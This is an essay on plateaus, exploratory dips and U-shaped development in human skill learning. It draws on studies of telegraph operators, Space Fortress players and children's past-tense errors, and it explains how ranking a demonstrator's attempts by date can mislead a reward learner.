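If average performance doesn't rise between two attempts, the later one is as likely to be worse as better. This is true both on a plateau, where average performance has stopped improving but may improve later, and at a final limit, where it can't improve further. The two look alike while practice is still going on. A boat player who has touched about six yellow buoys per try for a month may have reached the most anyone can touch in the time allowed, or she may find a better route tomorrow.

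The psychologist Wayne Gray distinguishes plateaus from asymptotes in *Plateaus and Asymptotes* (2017). An *asymptote* is a real limit on performance, while a *plateau* is a "spurious" one that the person could still pass. The newsletter Performance Science Digest gives examples from athletics. The four-minute mile was a plateau until Roger Bannister broke it, and high jumpers were at a plateau until they began going over the bar backwards. Running 100 metres in under eight seconds is more likely to be beyond an asymptote.

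The difference affects which reward learner is suitable. Someone at an asymptote is doing about as well as she can, so a method that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator may work on her attempts. If she is on a plateau, the same method would wrongly infer preferences from the limits of her technique. Matuschak's *Performance plateaus often require a change in approach to surmount* gives an example from the psychologists Chase and Ericsson. A man practising to remember longer lists of digits was stuck until he replaced rehearsal with a mnemonic technique. An observer who saw only the plateau might have inferred that he liked repeating digits.

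### Bryan and Harter's telegraph operators

The idea of a plateau goes back to William Bryan and Noble Harter, who published studies of telegraph operators in 1897 and 1899. They tested how fast students could send and receive Morse code and plotted each student's progress over weeks of practice. *Motor Control in Keyboard Tasks and Research on Morse Code Copy* (Mullins, 1992) recounts that the curves for receiving rose, flattened and then rose again. The curves for sending had no flat stretch.

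Bryan and Harter explained the plateau by a hierarchy of habits. A beginner listens for single letters, and a more advanced student listens for words and then phrases. During the plateau, the student recognises letters about as fast as possible, but doing so leaves no attention for words. Once recognising letters becomes automatic, the student can start listening for words, and speed rises again. If this is right, the student is learning throughout the plateau, although the score doesn't change.

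Some of their other findings fit this explanation. Operators received ordinary language faster and more accurately than coded text, which contains no familiar words. Experts could also lag 15 to 20 words behind the incoming signal, as Chase and Ericsson mention in *Skilled Memory* (1981), and it is hard to see how anyone could do that one letter at a time.

They also found that a flat stretch can last for years without being a limit. Many operators practised daily at the usual rate and got no faster until a new position required a higher rate, which they then reached easily. Students enjoyed sending but regarded practice in receiving as "painful and fatiguing drudgery", so boredom may also help explain why only receiving had a plateau.

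### The phantom plateau

Mullins writes that later researchers could not replicate the plateaus and that their validity has become uncertain. If students progress from letters to words, they should find sentences easier to receive than random letters. But Tulloss found that sentences, unrelated words, nonsense material and random letters differed little in difficulty.

Fred Keller, who studied Morse training in the 1940s, found only one difficult stage. It came when students moved up to five words per minute, where the signals were closer together and the instructor no longer identified each one immediately. This suggests that a change in the training caused the trouble, not a change in the students' habits. Keller titled his 1958 article on the dispute "The Phantom Plateau".

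Radio amateurs kept reporting plateaus anyway. Humphrey (1974) writes in *How to Break the 10-Words-Per-Minute Code Barrier* that anyone who does not get stuck at about ten words per minute is lucky. A Navy lieutenant quoted in the article suspected that some people can copy fast code and others can't, which would make the plateau an asymptote for the second group.

Average curves can't settle whether plateaus are real, because they hide flat stretches in individual curves. A flat stretch in one student's curve isn't conclusive either, since it may be noise. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) analyses a long record of people doing a simple assembly task, using a statistical method that separates trend from noise. The departures from a smooth learning curve reflected long-term trends, not just noise. Real plateaus therefore seem quite likely, even if Bryan and Harter's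 explanation for theirs is doubtful.

### Learning behind a flat score

Modern studies have used more than one measure at a time, and a learner who is stuck on one is often changing on another.

Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024), in *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, asked 20 people to learn to ride a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. They practised for ten minutes a day on eight days, and the researchers measured how far they could ride along a 20-metre path. Nobody could ride it by the end of the first day. Fifteen eventually began to improve quickly, but their first clear improvement came anywhere from the first day to the eighth. A curve that starts slowly fitted the results better than the usual curve, which rises fastest at the beginning (a typical error of 1.30 metres against 2.25).

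The other five never reached the stage of rapid improvement. From their distances alone, they seemed to be learning nothing, but four of the five had more trouble riding a *normal* bicycle after the last session than on the fifth day, and needed between 3 and 13 more attempts to cover the 20 metres. Magnard and colleagues conclude that people unlearn the old skill before they get better at the new one.

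The ten fastest learners had the opposite problem. Their distance levelled off because the path was only 20 metres long, but they kept improving, and their handlebars wobbled less.

The choice of measure also mattered in *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* (Orth, Davids and colleagues, 2018). Eight beginners set out to climb the same route 42 times over seven weeks, and one dropped out. The researchers judged fluency mainly by *jerk*, which is higher when a climber makes many separate small movements. Some climbers improved gradually and others suddenly. Those who improved suddenly appeared to have discovered a new way of positioning their bodies against the wall. One climber did not improve in jerk but did improve in the distance climbed.

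It can also be unclear whose aim the score should reflect. *Learning in Neurofeedback is Heterogenous and Does Not Guarantee ADHD Symptom Improvement* (Kuznetsova, de Beus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 38 training sessions for each of 100 children with ADHD. The children played computer games that gave them points for changing their brain waves, although 42 of them unknowingly received feedback from someone else's recording. Most children learned to control the relevant brain waves, but their learning curves had many shapes, and learning did not reliably predict whether their symptoms improved. A child could therefore get steadily better at earning points without making any progress towards what the parents wanted from the treatment.

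### What a plateau does to the reward

On a plateau, ranking attempts by date gets about half of the untied pairs wrong. If nothing else changed, these errors would roughly cancel out and the attempts would barely affect the direction of the learned reward. But a player's style, speed or effort can keep changing while her success stays flat, and a reward learned from date order will favour any steady change.

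Suppose the boat player wants only to touch yellow buoys and has reached a plateau. She has also started sounding the boat's horn, which has no effect, and she sounds it a little more on every try.

| Try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow buoys | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Horn blasts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

These tries make 28 pairs. The later try has more yellow buoys in 8 of them, fewer in 8, and the same number in 12. The true reward, one point per yellow buoy, therefore matches the order of the dates in only 8 pairs, while a reward of one point per horn blast matches it in all 28. A machine trained on the horn reward would sound the horn constantly and earn nothing for going near a buoy.

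Including the period when she was improving only partly helps. Suppose she touched 1, 2, 3 and 4 yellow buoys on four earlier tries, with no horn blasts. There are now 66 pairs, and the later try is better in 46 of the 54 that aren't tied. That is an order accuracy of 85%, the level at which T-REX still worked on Hopper. The four early tries force the weight on yellow buoys to be positive. But on the plateau she sometimes touches one fewer buoy than on the previous try and sounds the horn once more, so any reward that reproduces the full date order must give a horn blast more weight than a yellow buoy. With enough training by gradient descent, a blast ends up worth two buoys.

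A fall in effort could have the same effect. In *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning*, Lu, Marghetis and Yang (2022) model a learner whose skill grows only while the task is harder than she can comfortably manage. If the difficulty never changes, her performance levels off, her motivation falls and she works for shorter and shorter periods. If real learners behave this way, a reward learner could infer from a plateau that the player's aim is to stop early.

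Some of these changes may matter to the learner, though. The cyclists' steadier handlebars were an improvement that the distance didn't reflect, and a player who gets the same score with less effort may be glad of it. A useful refinement and a pointless habit can look the same in the record, so the observer has to know something about the task to tell them apart.

### Finding a plateau when there are scores

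The best first step is to check the score itself. A score that can't go any higher will look flat, like the 20-metre rides. Changes in scoring can also create or hide a plateau. Kuznetsova and colleagues' training software changed its reward thresholds after the fifth session, so they left the first five sessions out of their analysis of how much time the children spent earning rewards.

The observer can then fit a straight line to the suspected plateau and see whether the line rises. Twenty flat-looking scores are weak evidence of a plateau. Even if the line fitted through them is perfectly flat, average performance could still plausibly have risen by about 1.5σ from the first attempt to the last, where σ is, as before, the standard deviation of single results. A rise that large would give the last attempt an 86% chance of beating the first. With a hundred attempts, the plausible rise is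 about 0.7σ.

*Changepoint analysis* can help when the observer doesn't know where a plateau might start. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) combines it with a few simple rules to find periods of change in one person's performance. A basic version works as follows.

1. Fit one straight line to all the scores.
2. Try every possible break in the record, with a separate line on each side.
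3. Keep the break that reduces the squared error most, but only if the reduction is larger than a fixed penalty.
4. Repeat the search within each piece, and treat any long piece with a slope near zero as a possible plateau.

The penalty is there because an extra break always improves the fit a little, even in pure noise. Donner and Hardy's tests on simulated players showed that the penalty doesn't prevent every false alarm.

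The longer the flat stretch, the more it affects the reward. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance* (2026) marks the trial at which each person's error rate became stable. On a solvable problem, people took a median of 10 trials to reach that point and stopped after a median of 3 more. In a record with 10 learning trials and 3 flat ones, only 3 of the 78 pairs of trials lie entirely within the flat part. If the person had continued for 30 flat trials, 435 of the 780 pairs (56%) would lie there.

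Scores help much less in deciding whether a flat stretch is a plateau or a limit. Clarke and Hunt recommend *asymptotic regression*, which estimates a person's starting point, rate of change and asymptote from repeated scores. But if the boat player levels off at six buoys on her usual route, the estimated asymptote will be about six, even if a better route would allow ten, because the estimate reflects her current way of playing.

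A change in what the learner has to do can be more informative, as it was for the telegraph operators who took faster jobs. Performance can also level off within a practice session and may then improve further after a long delay without any practice in between, as Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase*. They tested delays of 24 to 48 hours. Flat scores at the end of one evening therefore don't mean that the next evening's scores will be flat.

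### When there are no scores

An observer without scores can still plot each feature of the behaviour against the attempt number. If nothing changes over a long stretch, the player has probably settled into one way of playing. The observer can then learn little about her aim from the dates of those attempts, but using them can't make the estimate of her aim much worse either.

It is more worrying when some features stop changing and others start. In the horn example, the number of yellow buoys rises for the first few tries and levels off, and then the horn blasts begin to increase. The player could have reached a plateau and be developing a mannerism, or she could have mastered the buoys and moved on to a second goal. The plot is therefore a reason to suspect that the horn is a mannerism, but it isn't enough to confirm it.

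Shorter sessions would fit Lu and colleagues' account of a plateau, but the player might just have less free time. Other people's records are a poor guide to the timing, because the first improvement on the reversed bicycle came anywhere from the first day to the eighth.

The most reliable approach is to score some attempts from the beginning and end of the suspected plateau. With five from each end, chance could easily produce a difference of σ between the averages, so only a larger rise would suggest improvement. With twenty from each end, a rise of about 0.6σ would be enough. If nobody can score any attempts, it is safer to treat the order within that stretch as unknown.

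## Recognising a dip caused by exploration

A player on a plateau can keep doing what she does well or try something else, which often lowers her score at first. If she replaces a way of steering she has practised for a hundred tries with one she has never used, she will probably hit more rocks for a while, even if the new way is better in the long run. Or she may touch a red buoy on purpose to find out what it does. If touching it loses her points, she has learned something useful, but this later attempt has a worse score than the ones before it.

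In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt treat such falls, or dips, as signs that the person is inventing and testing new methods. When a new method works, performance leaps above the level that slow, steady improvement would have reached. Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, quote Gray and Lindstedt's view that capturing and studying dips "may well be the most important and overlooked task" of 120 years of experimental psychology.

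Many experiments fail, so a dip may not lead to any improvement. A biography of Gray published by the National Academies says only that dips "sometimes" signal the discovery of a new method, so a leap can also come without a dip.

### Player 3534

Destefano and Gray studied nine students who played Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists developed for research on skill. Each student played 248 five-minute games over 31 hours. Their average score rose along a smooth, textbook curve, but none of the nine individual curves looked like it. Every player improved, but with plateaus, dips and leaps.

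The player flies a small ship around a fortress. To destroy the fortress, she must hit it ten times, at least a quarter of a second apart, and then twice in quick succession. Mines also appear and chase the ship, and she can't damage the fortress while a mine is on the screen. She earns points for destroying the fortress and mines, and for flying well. A new mine appears five seconds after she destroys the fortress or the previous mine, so a player who can destroy the fortress in less than five seconds can stop mines from appearing.

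Player 3534 tried this in game 74. The number of fortresses destroyed rose sharply, the number of mines fell, and the score dropped by about 2,000 points, roughly 20% below recent games. The extra fortresses didn't make up for the points lost on mines, and the player gave up the tactic immediately.

In a later, longer episode, the player's score was flat from hour 15 to hour 18, fell in hour 19 and rose sharply in hour 20. Hour 19 looks like the result of a bad night's sleep. All four components of the score fell, and the player collected fewer bonuses and missed more shots. But the player destroyed as many fortresses and mines as in hour 18.

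To find out why, Destefano and Gray counted how many mines the player destroyed within one second of destroying the fortress. This number held steady in hour 19 and then rose steeply in hours 20 and 21. It reflects the best tactic any player found, which is to weaken the fortress, aim where a mine will probably appear, shoot the mine when it does, and then finish off the fortress. The tactic needs a different flight path. Destefano and Gray infer that practising this path made the player fly and shoot worse in hour 19, and that the player could exploit it from hour 20.

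That is a plausible reading, though they chose the episode after seeing the scores and devised the one-second measure to explain it. A poor hour followed by an unrelated discovery could produce a similar record. The steady number of fortresses and mines destroyed is the best evidence against this, because a tired player would probably have destroyed fewer.

### Stopping at game 74 or at game 248

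If the record stopped at game 74, a time-ordered ranking would place the failed tactic above everything the player had done before. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the player had been destroying 25 fortresses and 30 mines per game, and in game 74 destroyed 35 fortresses and 15 mines. If a fortress is worth 100 points and a mine 200, the tactic gains 1,000 points from fortresses and loses 3,000 from mines.

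A reward that ranks game 74 above game 73 must give ten extra fortresses more weight than 15 lost mines. It must therefore count a fortress as worth more than one and a half mines, when a fortress is really worth half a mine. Both weights can still have the right sign, because the player had been destroying more fortresses and more mines over the first 73 games. But the reward favours the wrong one of the two tactics, and a machine that followed it would spend its time keeping mines off the screen.

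A single game may not do this much damage, since game 74 appears in only 73 of the 2,701 pairs, and a reward learner that stops training early may not fit them. It would be more likely to fit the pairs from a longer experiment. If the player had kept to the tactic until game 80 and the record had stopped there, 511 of 3,160 pairs (16%) would have compared the tactic with the earlier way of playing, and the tactic would have been ranked higher in all of them.

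If the record runs to game 248, game 74 is the later game in 73 pairs and the earlier one in 174. If the player went back to 25 fortresses and 30 mines in game 75, ranking by date puts game 75 above game 74, so a fortress must be worth *less* than one and a half mines. No weights can satisfy both this requirement and the previous one, and most of game 74's pairs now count against the tactic.

At the start of training, game 74 has a net count of +73 in the short record and −101 in the full one. The count becomes negative only when the record is longer than 147 games, so an observer who had 100 games, 26 of them played after the player abandoned the tactic, would still give the tactic credit at first.

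By the same arithmetic, the eight games of hour 19 have an average net count of +48 in the full record, compared with +152 for the 96 games that follow. The successful tactic therefore has much more influence than the clumsy flying before it. If the record ended with hour 19, those eight games would average +144, and there would be no leap to outweigh them.

### Exploration without a dip

Rahman and Gray, in *SpotLight on Dynamics of Individual Learning*, examined the same nine players and found that exploration may not show in the total score at all. The best performer, Player 7, tried many different flight paths over about 30 games while the score was still rising quickly. In game 81, the player began flying in small circles around the fortress, and one component of the score fell from 3,424 to 39. Within seven games the circles were much tighter. A leap followed, and the player kept flying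 in circles until the end. The experimenters had recommended small circles at the start, so Player 7 was learning to use a known method rather than inventing one.

Player 2, who performed worst, had two leaps and no major dips. The second leap came when the player started avoiding the fortress and concentrating on mines. The table compares averages over 50 games before and after the change.

| Per game | Before | After |
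|---|---|---|
| Fortresses destroyed | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Mines destroyed | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| Missiles fired | 318 | 99.3 |
| Times the player's ship was destroyed | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Total score | 7,091 | 8,067 |

Dates are a good substitute for scores here. Given how much the scores varied, and assuming normal distributions, a game from after the change has about an 86% chance of outscoring one from before it. But in more than 99% of such pairs, the player would destroy fewer fortresses in the later game. A reward learner given only data on fortresses and mines would probably infer that the player wanted to leave the fortress alone, although destroying it earns 100 points. The scores rose because the player saved missiles, protected the ship and destroyed more mines.

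Rahman and Gray think Player 2's tactic could never lead to the highest scores, however much the player practised. A reward that penalised destroying fortresses would keep a machine stuck on the same tactic.

### How often a new method begins with a drop

The Lumosity records show how common such drops are among people practising much simpler games. Donner and Hardy fitted several learning curves, joined end to end, to most players' records. Performance fell immediately after 78% of the joins. In more than 80% of cases, the new curve rose above the continuation of the old one within 50 plays.

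A dip of fifty plays would be brief for someone with 500, but it is longer than many entire records of practice. A record of twenty attempts could end before the player recovers. The depth of the drop wouldn't help much to predict what comes next, because Donner and Hardy found that it was little related to how far ahead the player was 25 to 100 plays later. Players also improved after joins where performance hadn't dropped at all.

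A simple explanation is that practice improves people's skill with a particular method more than their skill at the task as a whole. Donner and Hardy cite Delaney and colleagues, who proposed that people follow a separate learning curve for each method. Someone who switches to a new method then starts near the beginning of its curve, after getting far along the curve for the old one.

One man practised mental multiplication for 500 sessions before researchers taught him a more efficient method for problems with a two-digit multiplier. He was slower on these at first than his earlier learning curve predicted. The method didn't apply to problems with a one-digit multiplier, and for most of those, a single curve fitted his times before and after he learned it as well as two separate curves did. Tiredness or boredom should have slowed him on both kinds of problem, so the comparison helps rule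 them out.

People also don't always change methods all at once. In other arithmetic experiments, participants could calculate an answer or recall it from memory, and they alternated between the two an average of two or three times per problem. A record can therefore mix good and bad attempts for some time, without a single obvious dip.

### The price of a faster method

When a player changes method of her own accord, the observer has to guess when and why. Experiments with software avoid this problem because the researchers decide when people change.

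In *On User Behaviour Adaptation Under Interface Change* (Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, 2014), people steered a ball through mazes on a screen. One interface used the arrow keys, and each press moved the ball 20 pixels. Another required a sequence of four unrelated keys for each move but moved the ball 120 pixels, or 30 per key press. People who switched to the harder interface after 20 mazes took much longer at first. Over their second set of 20 mazes with it, they were faster on average than they had been with the arrow keys.

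In a separate test, people practised with both interfaces in turn, and the harder one became the faster of the two after about nine mazes. A simplified example based on these results shows why it matters when a record ends. Suppose someone completes 20 mazes with the arrow keys and then nine with the harder interface, all nine slower than any of the first 20. The later maze is slower in all 180 pairs that compare the two interfaces, so a reward learner would probably infer that this person likes to take a long time. If the person then completes 31 more mazes with the harder interface, all faster than any of the first 20, the later maze is faster in 620 of the 800 such pairs (78%).

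Rosman and colleagues suspect that many users would abandon a better interface out of frustration before getting that far, though they didn't observe anyone doing so. They let participants choose an interface after each round of practice, and up to 40% chose the arrow keys during the first eight rounds. They also found that an interface of intermediate difficulty made the change much less disruptive.

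How far performance falls depends on how different the new method is. In *Dips and Ceilings*, Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues tested a program called Blur, which lets people type a command's name instead of clicking on it. All 20 participants soon switched to it without being told to. Their average time for a task rose only from 20.5 to 20.9 seconds on the first try after switching, and by the third try it matched that of people using the mouse. With more practice, and instructions to use Blur as much as possible, they were 17% faster than with the mouse.

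The participants could also have used the software's Alt shortcuts, hard-to-remember key sequences that reach most commands, but nobody tried them until the researchers required it. Tasks then took an average of 20 seconds, about twice as long as with the mouse. Deep dips may therefore be rare in records of voluntary practice, partly because people avoid methods that would cause them. That makes ranking attempts by date more reliable, but a record without dips may also come from someone who has settled for a slow method.

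### Exploration or an off-day?

The obvious objection is that scores go up and down anyway. The size of the 20% drop in game 74 isn't unusual. Player 2's scores had a standard deviation of about 10% of the average before the change of tactic. If player 3534's scores varied as much, chance alone would produce five or six games in 248 that were at least 20% below average, and someone looking for exploration could invent an explanation for each.

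Statistical methods for finding changes in performance can't establish whether exploration caused a dip. Collins, Sense and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Drivers of Change Points in Individual Learning*, list noise, choice of strategy and changes in memory as possible reasons for sudden changes in individual performance. A commenter on their presentation asked whether the detection method itself might be producing some of the apparent changes late in practice.

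Donner and Hardy answer some of these doubts better. They removed isolated low scores before fitting the curves. To check whether their procedure created the drops, they joined pieces of real curves in random order, analysed the result in the same way and subtracted any drop that appeared there. The pattern was similar whether players had taken a long or a short time over the surrounding plays, which makes forgetting after a long break a less likely explanation. Forgetting also wouldn't explain why players ended up better than before. But we can't tell from scores alone whether any particular player had changed method.

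The best evidence of exploration is in the learner's behaviour. Ding, Niyogi and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis testing governs strategic motor learning*, asked 560 people to move a cursor to a target, and secretly rotated the cursor's path by 60°. Participants had to discover that they should aim 60° to one side. Early on, their movements varied far more in direction than before the rotation, with a standard deviation of 47° to 64° depending on the group. By the end, the standard deviation had fallen to between 13° and 22°.

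These errors clustered in a few directions. Many people aimed straight at the target, 60° to the wrong side, or in the opposite direction, as if testing particular ideas about what had happened to the cursor. Ding and colleagues point out that lapses of attention should occur throughout the task and that errors due to tiredness should become more common, but these errors were most common early and then faded. The task encouraged deliberate exploration, since participants were told to explore and saw the result of each movement only after a delay, so it doesn't show how often people explore in ordinary practice. But it suggests that errors may come from exploration when they cluster around a few alternatives and fade with practice.

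| | Luck | Off-day | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of playing | The usual one | The usual one, done badly | A different one |
| Results that get worse | Any | Most of them | Some, while others hold steady or improve |
| Duration | Usually one attempt | Usually one session | Until the player masters or drops the new method |
| Timing | Any time | Often late in a session or after poor sleep | Often early, or after a plateau |

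Game 74 is a convincing case of exploration because the number of fortresses destroyed rose sharply while the number of mines fell. Bad luck or tiredness is unlikely to make a player so much better at destroying fortresses. Player 7's change in game 81 is just as clear, since Rahman and Gray could map the flight paths and see the circles. The case for exploration in hour 19 is less certain, because the evidence for a new path comes mainly from worse flying and from what happened an hour later.

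An observer can also check a part of the task that the suspected new method doesn't affect, as with the one-digit multiplication problems. If the boat player has changed how she turns, her speed on straight stretches should stay about the same. If she is slower there too, she may just be tired. Asking her is better still, and a note written at the time is more reliable than her memory months later.

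Without scores, an observer can often see that a player has changed her method but not what effect the change had. A new way of steering could mark the start of a dip, or it could already be an improvement. Whether she keeps it is useful evidence. If she drops it after one try, as player 3534 did, she probably found that it didn't work, and if she keeps it for fifty, she probably thinks it is worth having. When the record ends soon after the change, the observer lacks this evidence, and assuming that later attempts are better favours the new method just when it is most likely to be doing badly. Scoring a few attempts from before and after the change would show whether performance fell, but only more attempts, or the player herself, could show whether she meant to carry on with the new method.

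## Recognising U-shaped development

A learner can keep using a new method and still do worse than before for years. Some children say "went" at two, sometimes say "goed" at four, and reliably say "went" by ten. Psychologists call this U-shaped development because a graph of performance against age falls and then rises again.

U-shaped development lasts much longer than a dip. In the Lumosity records, players who changed course usually overtook their old learning curve within 50 plays, whereas errors like "goed" continue from about age three into the school years. The early and late successes also come from different processes. At two, a child says "went" because she has memorised it, but at ten she also knows the rule for forming past tenses and that "go" is an exception. An observer who heard her only at those two ages would notice no change in this word.

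### "Went", "goed", "went"

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180 are irregular. *Overregularisation* means adding -ed to one of these, as in "goed" or "eated". In *Overregularization* (1990), Marcus, Ullman and colleagues counted such errors among 11,514 irregular past-tense forms from the recorded conversations of 69 children.

The errors were rare, making up 2.5% of the median child's irregular past-tense forms. An expanded version of the study with 83 children, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), gives the same figure. The recordings contain no stage in which "goed" replaces "went", though many textbooks describe one. Even Abe, the boy with by far the highest error rate at 23%, said "went" 113 times, "goed" 53 times and "wented" four times.

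A low average error rate could hide a short period of very frequent errors. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% of forms wrong for one month would average only 3.3%. Marcus and colleagues therefore looked at each month separately. In each child's worst month, the error rate was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and 50% for Abe.

It is harder to show that the children got worse. When errors are this rare, a small early sample may contain none by luck. If a child's error rate is a constant p, the chance that the first n forms are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Marcus and colleagues calculated this probability for the five children whose recordings began early enough.

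| Child | Correct forms before the first error | Overall error rate | Chance of such a run if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 424 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Sarah | 253 | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| Allison | 30 | 6.1% | 15% |
| Naomi | 16 | 8.7% | 23% |
| Eve | 8 | 7.3% | 54% |

Adam and Sarah almost certainly got worse, but the other three records are too short to tell. Adam also got worse on verbs he had earlier used correctly, which made up 15 of the 23 he overregularised.

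Recovery is very slow. Adam and Sarah made their first errors shortly before they turned three, and their error rates had not begun to fall when their recordings ended at about age five. Marcus and colleagues cite or calculate error rates of 2.8% for first-graders, 0.8% for fourth-graders and, very roughly, 0.004% for adults. These figures come from different people in different situations, so they indicate only roughly how long recovery takes.

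To explain the pattern, Marcus and colleagues propose that children memorise irregular forms first and learn the -ed rule later. If a child can't recall "went" quickly enough, she applies the rule and says "goed". Hearing "went" for several more years makes it easier to recall. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) disputes this account and argues that Abe, Adam and Sarah each overregularised for a substantial period. It also points out that most children's overall error rates would be low even if "goed" were a genuine alternative in their grammar, so the low rates don't prove that the errors are lapses of memory.

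### Balancing blocks

A theory can also make a child worse at a physical task. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974) asked 44 children in Geneva, aged between four and a half and nine and a half, to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar. About a year later, 23 of them did the task again. Some blocks had evenly distributed weight and balanced at the middle. Others were heavier at one end, some because of metal hidden inside.

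Thomas and Johnson (2025), in their *Introduction* to Karmiloff-Smith's selected papers, summarise what happened at each age:

- **Four to five:** children moved a block along the bar, letting go and catching it, until they felt it balance.
- **Six to seven:** children believed that everything balances at its middle. They kept starting there and made more errors than the younger children.
- **Eight to nine:** children stopped to consider the weight first, and some could explain that a block may be heavier on one side.

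Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder were more interested in how children went about the task than in how often they succeeded, so their study is better evidence for the change of method than for the size of the fall. A follow-up with the same children a year later supported the order of the methods. Age was only a rough guide to which method a child used, though. Some of the children also built toy railways, and a child might test a theory in one task but simply try to succeed in the other.

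The centre theory may also change what a child counts as a good result. If a weighted block balances off-centre, a child trying to balance it has succeeded, but one trying to confirm the theory has found evidence against it. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder concluded that children treated the same result in both ways. The number of blocks balanced may therefore be a poor measure of what a six-year-old is trying to do.

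Suppose an observer has videos of one child balancing unevenly weighted blocks at five and at seven, and ranks the later ones higher. The later attempts more often begin with the middle of the block on the bar, so a reward learner would learn to reward that placement. A machine with this reward would place every unevenly weighted block at its middle and drop it. If the observer tested the machine only on evenly weighted blocks, it would succeed every time and the observer would miss the fault.

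### Sums with numbers on both sides

Practice at one kind of problem can interfere with solving another. Gilroy's *A mathematical problem that just doesn't add up* describes research by the psychologist Nicole McNeil on problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + _. The missing number is 9, but a child who is used to writing a total after the equals sign might answer 12.

*U-shaped development in math* (2007) tested 87 children aged 7 to 11. Performance fell from age 7 to 9 and rose from 9 to 11. A second group of 35 children showed the same fall from 7 to 9. Theories of *change resistance* predict this pattern, because years of ordinary sums strengthen habits that don't suit the new problems. To do well later, a child has to understand that the equals sign means both sides have the same value.

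Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2014) cite four earlier works that found no link between age and performance on these problems, three that found a U-shaped pattern and one that found steady improvement. They also report that performance depends more on nationality than on general ability. Differences in teaching could explain this. If so, the fall at nine may result from how some children are taught rather than being a stage every child goes through.

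### Real declines and apparent ones

Psychologists disagree about how common U-shaped development is. Marcus and colleagues cite Strauss (1982) for the view that preferring general rules to exceptions is typical of cognitive development as a whole. Marcovitch and Lewkowicz (2004), in *U-Shaped Functions*, go further and call such regressions a hallmark of development. They compare a child who has just learned the -ed rule to a tadpole still clumsy with its new legs. They consider an error rate of 2.5% enough for a U because children made fewer errors before.

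Pauls, Macha and Petermann (2013), in *U-Shaped Development*, accept that U-shaped curves exist but say it is still unclear whether they reflect real development or how researchers measured it. They also suspect that published studies contain too few of these curves. Designers of developmental tests usually expect every question to get easier with age, and they tend to drop questions that don't.

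Pauls and colleagues describe three explanations that Siegler gave in 2004. A child may adopt a more systematic method before she knows enough to use it properly, as with the blocks. A new method may demand so much attention that she does worse until it becomes easier, which is close to an ordinary dip. Finally, two abilities may improve at different rates. In a physical example of uneven growth, babies make stepping movements soon after birth and then stop for most of the first year, mainly because their legs gain weight faster than strength. When researchers held these babies in water, the stepping came back.

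The choice of measure can create or remove a U-shaped curve. Marcus and colleagues counted only past-tense forms, so they left out sentences like "Yesterday I go". Young children often say such things, and they begin to overregularise at about the time they stop. Counting these sentences as errors would lower the early scores and could remove the U.

| | "Go" | "Went" | "Goed" | Correct past-tense forms | Correct overall |
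|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| Later | 5 | 92 | 3 | 97% | 92% |

She has got slightly worse by Marcus and colleagues' measure, but she has improved a great deal if "go" also counts as an error. Their measure suits their question of how a child forms the past tense once she has decided to use it. Someone who wants to know whether her speech is getting better should probably count all three forms.

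The way researchers collect the data also affects how deep the U is. In an experiment by Kuczaj, children heard a verb and then had to put it in the past tense. The error rate was 29% at ages three to four, 49% at five to six and 1% at seven to eight, a far deeper U than in ordinary conversation. Marcus and colleagues argue that hearing "swing" just beforehand makes "swinged" more likely. In Abe's conversations, an adult had used the basic form of the verb before 10.4% of his errors and 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs.

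Comparing different children can also suggest a decline that never happened. If the seven-year-olds in a study had a better teacher than the nine-year-olds, the averages could fall with age even though no child got worse. Chance produces many apparent U's too, since the middle of three equally good age groups will have the lowest average a third of the time. Records that follow the same child, like those of Adam and Sarah, are therefore much stronger evidence of a real decline. They are also the right comparison for someone who wants to learn a reward from one person's record.

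### Where the recording stops

Suppose a learner's performance at five stages is 8, 5, 3, 6 and 9, and an observer takes one attempt from each stage. The table shows the results of ranking these attempts by date when the record ends at different stages. The last column gives the drift, which is the average change from the earlier attempt to the later one.

| Last stage recorded | Levels | Pairs in the right order | Drift |
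|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 8, 5, 3 | 0 of 3 | −3.3 |
| Fourth | 8, 5, 3, 6 | 2 of 6 | −1.3 |
| Fifth | 8, 5, 3, 6, 9 | 6 of 10 | +0.6 |

If the record stops at the third stage, every pair is in the wrong order and the inferred reward is reversed. It is still reversed at the fourth stage, even though performance has just doubled from 3 to 6. The learner is still doing worse than at the start, but an observer who noticed the recent improvement might feel safe ranking by date.

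At the fifth stage, the reward finally has the right sign but is very weak. With performance as the only feature, the fitted weight is about 0.11 per point, so the model gives an attempt one point better only a 53% chance of being preferred. If the learner then stayed at 9 for another five stages, 26 of the 30 untied pairs (87%) would be in the right order.

The inferred reward also depends on where the record starts. A record covering only the third to fifth stages would contain 3, 6 and 9, with every pair in the right order. Two observers could therefore watch the same person for three stages each and infer opposite rewards.

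Even the complete record has a flaw. The attempts at levels 8 and 9 are both good, but the learner used a different method for each. The first attempt is the earlier one in all four of its pairs, so any feature found only in that attempt starts with a negative weight. In the block task, a reward learned from such a record could penalise sliding a block along the bar until it balances, although this works well.

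### What "goed" does to the reward

If a record of a child's speech ends at age four, ranking later utterances above earlier ones favours adding -ed to irregular verbs. "Goed" appears only in the later part of the record, so a reward learner would infer that the child is trying to say it.

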